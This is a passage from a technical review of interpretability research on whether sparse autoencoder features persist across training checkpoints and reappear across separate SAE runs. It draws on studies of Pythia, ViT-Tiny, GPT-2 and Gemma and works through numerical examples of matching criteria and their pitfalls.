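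The larger model gives clearer evidence that the persistent latents mattered more. But the order of the control groups was the reverse of that in the smaller model, with the leaves mattering more than the non-persistent latents higher in the hierarchy. A latent's position in the hierarchy therefore doesn't reliably predict its importance.

Firing rate is another possible explanation, because removing a latent that fires more often changes the activations on more tokens. The researchers matched the leaves to the persistent latents by firing rate, but they matched the non-persistent group only by number, layer and level in the hierarchy. The paper also describes the ablation inconsistently, once as setting latents to zero and once as replacing them with their batch average, and that choice can change the result.

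In Pythia-160M, removing 19 of the 51 persistent latents caused nearly all the damage. Stecher and colleagues used another language model to label the latents, then grouped them by label confidence. Removing the 19 with low-confidence labels, many of which responded to fragments of characters or encoding errors, increased the loss by 0.91, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the 32 with higher-confidence labels, such as "words that introduce a sentence", increased it by only 0.001.

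The more readable latents met every criterion for persistence, yet the model did about as well with them ablated. Stecher and colleagues argue that these results answer the objection that they had merely found features of how text is split into tokens, but the ablation result, at least, seems to support that objection.

A latent can also keep its activation pattern while its effect on the model changes. Each latent has an output direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstructed activations when it fires. When the researchers gave the persistent latents in the finished model their output directions from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when they removed the latents altogether.

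By the end of training, 64% of active latents in the smaller model were below a persistent latent in the hierarchy, up from 31% at step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues describe the persistent latents as seeds around which later ones develop. However, the hierarchy records only which latents fire on the same tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that this correlational evidence doesn't establish how the structure forms.

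### Features that move between layers

A feature that disappears from one layer may have moved to another. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked features across layers and epochs in ViT-Tiny, a 12-layer vision transformer. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs and separately on Mixed 10, a smaller dataset with ten broad classes. They trained SAEs on the summary vector the transformer uses to classify the image.

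For each latent, they chose the layer and epoch where it was found as a reference point. They then scored how well its activations there matched those at every other layer and epoch, using rank correlation. A latent counted as detectable wherever its score exceeded half its best score away from the reference point. From these scores they calculated three quantities:

- Localisation is 1 if the latent is detectable in a single layer and 0 if it is equally detectable in all 12.
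- Drift is the change in the latent's average layer between the first and last 5% of the epochs in which it is active.
- Stability is the share of its active life, weighted by strength and localisation, that it spends within one layer of its main layer.

A latent is spread if its localisation is below 0.5. A latent that is not spread is migrating if it drifts by more than one layer, and stable if it drifts by less than half a layer and has a stability of at least 0.7. Some latents fit none of these definitions, such as one that is not spread and drifts by 0.8 layers.

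Localisation is 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of the latent's distribution over layers and H_max is the highest possible entropy. A latent equally detectable in three layers scores 1 − ln 3/ln 12 = 0.56, and one equally detectable in four scores 0.44, so a latent equally detectable in four or more layers counts as spread.

Latents migrated most often early in training, and they usually moved to earlier layers. At most 4% of the latents from any reference point moved to deeper layers. Where movement was strongest, latents moved an average of about 2.5 layers towards the input. A feature easiest to detect in layer 6 early in training might later be easiest to detect in layer 3 or 4.

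More features became stable in deep layers than in early layers, and they did so sooner. Some features from early layers remained detectable for much of training without being stable, because they didn't stay near one layer. Features found in middle and deep layers at the start of training tended to be short-lived. The broad pattern was similar in both datasets, but migration towards the input mostly affected early layers on ImageNet and later layers on Mixed 10.

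Järve and colleagues also counted class-specific latents, defined as those whose normalised activation for their top class was more than twice that for the runner-up. The counts combine latents from several layers.

| Reference epoch | Class-specific latents | All active latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 1,308 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 1,406 | 33% |

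The share increased mostly in the first 100 epochs. The researchers saw no notable connection between a latent's type and whether it migrated, so knowing that a latent stayed in place doesn't help determine whether it identifies a class.

The relative threshold makes lifetimes hard to interpret. A latent counts as detectable wherever its score exceeds half the best score it reaches away from its reference point. That cutoff is 0.45 for a latent whose best score is 0.9, but only 0.1 for one whose best score is 0.2. A long-lived latent may therefore only faintly resemble anything at other epochs. The study also covers one training run per dataset, and the researchers say stronger claims would need several.

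### When a failed match is not a lost feature

Tracking a feature depends on the SAE as well as the network. If an SAE fails to find a feature at one checkpoint, the feature will seem to have disappeared. SAEs trained on identical activations can learn different latents, so some matches would fail even if the network had not changed.

Comparing two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same checkpoint from different random starting points shows how much mismatch occurs when the network hasn't changed. Suppose these SAEs match on 60% of their latents, and SAEs from two different checkpoints match on 54%. The mismatch is 40% for the same checkpoint and 46% across checkpoints, so only the additional six percentage points are evidence of change in the network.

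Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis from other random starting points and found that the number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%. The count is therefore fairly reproducible, but two runs could each yield a different set of about 50 persistent latents.

In their smaller model, many features appeared to disappear. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents in layer 11, one of the four layers they tracked, fell from 612 to 39. That drop of 573 made up most of the net decline of 820 across all four layers. Yet the model's loss on new text continued to fall, so whatever had changed was not making it worse at prediction.

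By the end of training, most of the variation in that layer's activations lay in about 13 dimensions, compared with 84 at step 80,000. The SAE could no longer describe the activations well, and replacing them with its reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their mean. Training the SAE on ten times as much data yielded 38 active latents instead of 37. The collapse therefore reflects a real change in the network, but it doesn't show that hundreds of separate features vanished. The same information may have survived in a form that this kind of SAE can't separate.

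A linear probe can help tell these cases apart if the feature corresponds to a known label. If a new probe still decodes the label after the latent disappears, the information is still there. Järve and colleagues also suggest using probes instead of SAEs for features that already have labels, and they intend their own method for features nobody has named.

### Keeping one dictionary across checkpoints

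One way to avoid matching is to train an SAE at a single checkpoint and apply it to all the others. Järve and colleagues call this a fixed SAE. Unlike separate SAEs, it can miss a feature whose direction changes during training. Suppose a network represents stripes along the direction (1, 0) at epoch 10 and along (0, 1) at epoch 20. A latent that reads only the first direction will not respond to stripes at epoch 20, even though they are just as easy to decode. A separate SAE trained at epoch 20 could find the new direction, if it learns a latent for stripes at all.

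Järve and colleagues therefore scored each latent with both methods and kept the higher score. This leads to fewer features being wrongly recorded as lost but increases the risk of false matches, since each latent gets the best score from hundreds of candidates.

SAE-Track, a method from Xu and others, starts each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE, then trains it further. Latent 17 at one checkpoint becomes latent 17 at the next, so no matching is necessary. But latent 17 can gradually come to represent something else, and if the additional training is too brief, it may keep a direction that the network no longer uses.

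A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. It reads the activations that a token produces at every checkpoint and computes a single set of latent values, z. It then reconstructs the activations at checkpoint t as

ĥ_t = D_t · z + c_t

The matrix D_t contains an output direction for each latent at checkpoint t, and c_t is a constant. The direction's length indicates how much the latent contributes at that checkpoint. If a latent's lengths at four checkpoints are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, the feature appears between the second and third. If they are 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the feature is transient.

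The crosscoder allows a latent's direction to change but not its activation pattern, because z is the same at every checkpoint. Suppose a feature responds to all verbs early in training and later only to passive ones. A crosscoder might represent this as a "verb" latent that fades and a "passive verb" latent that grows. With separate SAEs, the same change could count as one surviving feature if the two activation patterns had a correlation of at least 0.5. The two methods would then give different numbers of births and deaths for the same network, though neither description is necessarily wrong.

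| Tracker | What makes it the same latent | How it can miss a surviving feature | How it can overstate persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | Similar activations | A new SAE doesn't find the feature | A loose cutoff accepts a different feature |
| Fixed SAE | The same weights | The feature changes direction | The old direction picks up a different feature |
| Warm start | The same position in the dictionary | Further training reassigns the latent | Too little training preserves an outdated latent |
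| Crosscoder | A shared value for every checkpoint | A gradual change is split between two latents | One latent combines related features from different checkpoints |

Stecher and colleagues chose separate SAEs so that they could compare latents after training instead of building the latents' identity into the model. A stronger test would apply a second tracking method to the same checkpoints and check whether the same features persist.

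### Persistence and the class

None of these tracking methods requires class labels. Stecher and colleagues selected latents by how long their activation patterns lasted and tested them by their effect on next-token loss, which covers every kind of prediction a language model makes. A latent for broken characters can be important for that loss but useless for deciding whether a film review is positive, and a sentiment latent that matters a great deal for reviews might barely affect the loss on general text.

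To find out whether a persistent feature identifies a class, an experimenter has to repeat the readout on labelled examples at each checkpoint. If a latent's activations at step 1,000 and at the end of training correlate at 0.9, but its AUC for positive reviews is 0.5 at both, the feature has lasted without carrying information about the class. If its AUC instead rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the correlation is only 0.4, the matching rule would record one feature disappearing and another appearing, even though the later latent may be a more accurate version of the earlier one.

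## Do other training runs find the same feature?

A feature that lasts through one training run may still be an accident of that run. To check, an experimenter can retrain the classifier from new random weights and see whether the new network learns the same feature. Fitting a second SAE to the original network tests whether the feature depends on the particular SAE used to find it.

### Interactions shared by several networks

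Units are hard to compare between networks, because unit 40 in one has no particular relation to unit 40 in another. An interaction belongs to a set of input parts, such as a motorbike's light and front wheel, so an experimenter can measure it on the same parts of the same sample in both networks. Li and Zhang did this for pairs of networks trained on the same task. Some pairs had the same architecture and different initial weights, while others had different architectures. If Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the sets of salient interactions that two networks have on one sample, the measure is

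γ = |Ω₁ ∩ Ω₂| / |Ω₁|

averaged over samples. The salience threshold for the second network stayed at 5% of its largest effect, while the threshold for the first rose from 5% to 30%. As it rose, γ increased within a range of about 0.5 to 0.95. For random sets of the same sizes, γ was usually below 0.05.

Suppose the first network has 30 salient interactions at the 5% threshold, the second has 40, and 18 are in both sets. Then γ is 18/30 = 0.60, but it would be 18/40 = 0.45 with the networks swapped. If only five of the first network's interactions pass the 30% threshold, and all five are among the 18, γ rises to 1. The high values thus describe a network's few strongest interactions, which need only a modest effect in the second network to count as shared. The measure also ignores sign, so an interaction that raises the score in one network and lowers it in the other still counts as shared.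 Sign consistency, β, doesn't detect such differences because it compares samples within one network.

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* extends the comparison to any number of networks. It keeps only the interactions that are salient in all of them and calculates their share of each network's interactions, separately for ordinary and OR interactions. This standard is demanding, because if each of four other networks independently had 80% of a network's interactions, only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of its interactions would be common to all five.

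The paper treats an interaction as a faithful concept if it can be extracted consistently from different networks. But a procedure that divided interactions into ordinary and OR types so as to make the networks agree would find more shared interactions than one applied to each network separately. Checking whether the same interactions appear in a network left out of the extraction would be a fairer test.

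Networks can also agree because their training data has the same flaw. In Li and Zhang's colour experiment, networks of three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-13) tended to take the same shortcut. A colour feature found in all three would not be an accident of one run, but its presence in all three would not make it more reliable.

An irrelevant feature can recur too. If the unused feature b in the toy classifier is easy to compute from the input, every retrained network may contain it without using it. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights can also retain the same irrelevant information, as the sentence networks did when they kept information about verb tense from their initial word vectors.

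### Matching latents between dictionaries

To compare two SAEs, an experimenter first has to decide which latents correspond. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired latents one to one, much as in the matching across checkpoints, but compared their weights instead of activations. They matched the encoder directions, which determine when latents fire, separately from the decoder directions, which latents add to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

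Shared latents are very unlikely to be chance matches between random directions, even though a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within 0.04 of zero, and even the best match among 32,768 random candidates would usually reach only about 0.15.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their initial weights, yet they shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents or allowing more of them to be active at once reduced it.

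Some of the unmatched latents had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. Its alignment with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A latent can therefore be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

Two SAEs can also perform similarly with different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on only 5 million tokens came close to the reference in reconstruction and in how well a single latent could identify a concept. The table shows how far the latents agreed for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

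| Training tokens | Both matchings give the same partner | Shared latents (cosines above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Having the same partner in both matchings is weak evidence of a common feature. In one poorly aligned pair from another type of SAE, one latent responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same index number. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they may have started from the same ones, which could increase the agreement between them.

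Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared random seed contributed to an earlier finding that SAEs on neighbouring layers have matching latents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

### The same space divided differently

Two dictionaries can describe the same part of activation space without sharing any latents. Suppose one has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same three dimensions. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, just below the cutoff, so no latents match under the rule.

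In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They called a latent stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

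The unstable latents were more reproducible as a group than individually. The main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also captured most of the variation among another's. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 known features in a shared two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from run to run, but a feature in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. This shows that crowding features into a plane can produce unstable latents, but not that all unstable latents arise this way. In GPT-2, the unstable latents spanned the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so they were far less confined than the features in the synthetic plane.

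The unstable latents also mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable latents and groups of unstable ones that were four times as large. On average, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the larger groups fired more often in total. Removing the unstable groups still did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction. These are averages over general text, so an individual unstable latent could be important for a rare class.

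When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable across training runs, but their automatic descriptions could still score well. A high rate of reappearance is therefore better evidence than a plausible description that a latent reflects something the network learned.

### Should SAEs have to agree?

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report how well separate SAE runs agree. If runs disagree, a label or a chain of connected latents worked out for one SAE may have to be worked out again for the next. They propose measuring agreement by matching the latents of two SAEs one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions. This score was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M.

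This average can't be compared directly with a share of matched latents. If every pair had a cosine of 0.80, the score would be 0.80 and all the latents would pass a cutoff of 0.7. If 75% of pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest had a cosine of 0.2, the score would be the same, but a quarter of the latents would fail. An average also hides differences between common and rare latents. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the mean cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

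SAEs can disagree with each other even when they have found the true features. In a synthetic test with 80 known features and 160 latents, the SAEs matched the known features with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute this to spare latents, several of which can match the same feature well. The gap also arises partly because the first average covers only the best 80 latents, while the second covers all 160. If the best 80 agreed at 0.95 and the spare 80 at 0.59, the overall average would be 0.77.

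Critics might object that a decomposition can be useful even if it isn't unique, and that strict standards could discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept single training runs for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measured stability across runs. That seems reasonable, as long as researchers still test the feature's effect when its stability score is high.

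The type of SAE affects agreement, although studies differ on how. The next table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2.

| SAE type | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

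The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK. But Song and colleagues found that TopK was among the most consistent types and that the standard ReLU SAE was less consistent. Their ReLU SAE had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average, and they chose the settings for each type that gave the best agreement. So no type is reliably the most stable across different ways of training and scoring SAEs.

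Researchers can also design SAEs to learn more similar features across training runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found an average cosine of only about 0.5 between TopK SAEs trained on the image network DINOv2. They therefore required every decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the data were the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), a decoder vector could be (1, 1) but not (3, 3), which lies outside the triangle they form. They report that a relaxed version, which allows small departures from this rule, is much more stable than a standard SAE and reconstructs the activations about as well.

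Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Both remedies make results easier to reproduce, but agreement is weaker evidence about the network when the method is designed to produce it. For example, SAEs that started from identical weights and trained on identical data would agree perfectly, but their latents would be no better.

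### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues tested whether they could predict from one run which latents would recur in others (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of three values of k, the number of latents active at once. They called a latent stable if its best match in each of the other two SAEs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of latents were stable with k = 64, 55.7% with k = 128 and 3.4% with k = 256. Most latents with k = 256 never fired, but even among those that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable.

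The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. With k = 64, it separated stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency. A classifier that used six statistics, including these two, reached 0.869. These scores exclude latents that matched in only one of the other two SAEs, which are probably the hardest to predict.

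Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse. They reasoned that every run would have to find an isolated direction, but would have more freedom in a crowded region. The matches seem to be real counterparts, at least in when they fire. Stable latents and their matches fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Lim and colleagues had checked this because a crowded latent has more nearby directions that it could match by accident. They did not test whether matched latents have the same effect on the model.

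A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers fitted to those models. On GPT-2, its AUC was 0.414, worse than guessing, until the researchers rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, which raised it to 0.772. The classifier also transferred poorly from an SAE early in training to one at the end. The method can avoid repeated runs, but the first set of labels still requires training several SAEs. Those SAEs were all trained on the data in the same order, so the labels may overstate how many latents would still appear if that order changed.

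### When a feature should recur

Asking for every latent to reappear in every SAE may be the wrong standard. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that a model's activations are sums of a few "atomic" features from a very large set. They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-fitted dictionary with m entries recovers every feature i for which

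p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Here p_i is the probability that feature i is active on an input, T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary makes T(m) smaller, so it also recovers rarer features. If C were 2 and T(m) were 0.01, the guarantee would cover features active on at least 2% of inputs.

On this theory, a common feature should reappear in every larger SAE, and in SAEs trained on other data where it is also common. Its absence from an SAE trained on data where it is rare would not count against it. For example, an SAE trained on chemistry papers may lack a latent for tennis because the papers hardly ever mention tennis.

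Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in each of five larger SAEs, with up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. The results are consistent with the theory but don't prove that atomic features exist, and a substantial minority of latents had no match.

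The theory also explains how a misleading latent could recur. It requires any two features to occur apart often enough for the SAE to separate them. If trees and pavements always appeared together in the training data, every run could learn the same blend of the two, and more runs on those data would not reveal the mistake. A small SAE can also blend features because it has fewer latents to represent them. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest SAE had separate latents for them. Changing the training data and the number of latents can therefore expose problems that would be missed by changing only the random seed.

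Two SAEs can represent the same class with different numbers of latents, so matching directions is only part of the comparison. For example, one SAE might have a latent that fires on 90 of 100 positive reviews, while another has three latents that fire on 35, 30 and 25 of them, with no overlap. The three latents together also cover 90 reviews, but the best single latent has a recall of 0.90 in the first SAE and only 0.35 in the second, and one-to-one matching may fail to match any of them. An experimenter should therefore also compare how well small groups of latents predict the class on new examples, and how much the network's accuracy falls when each group is removed.
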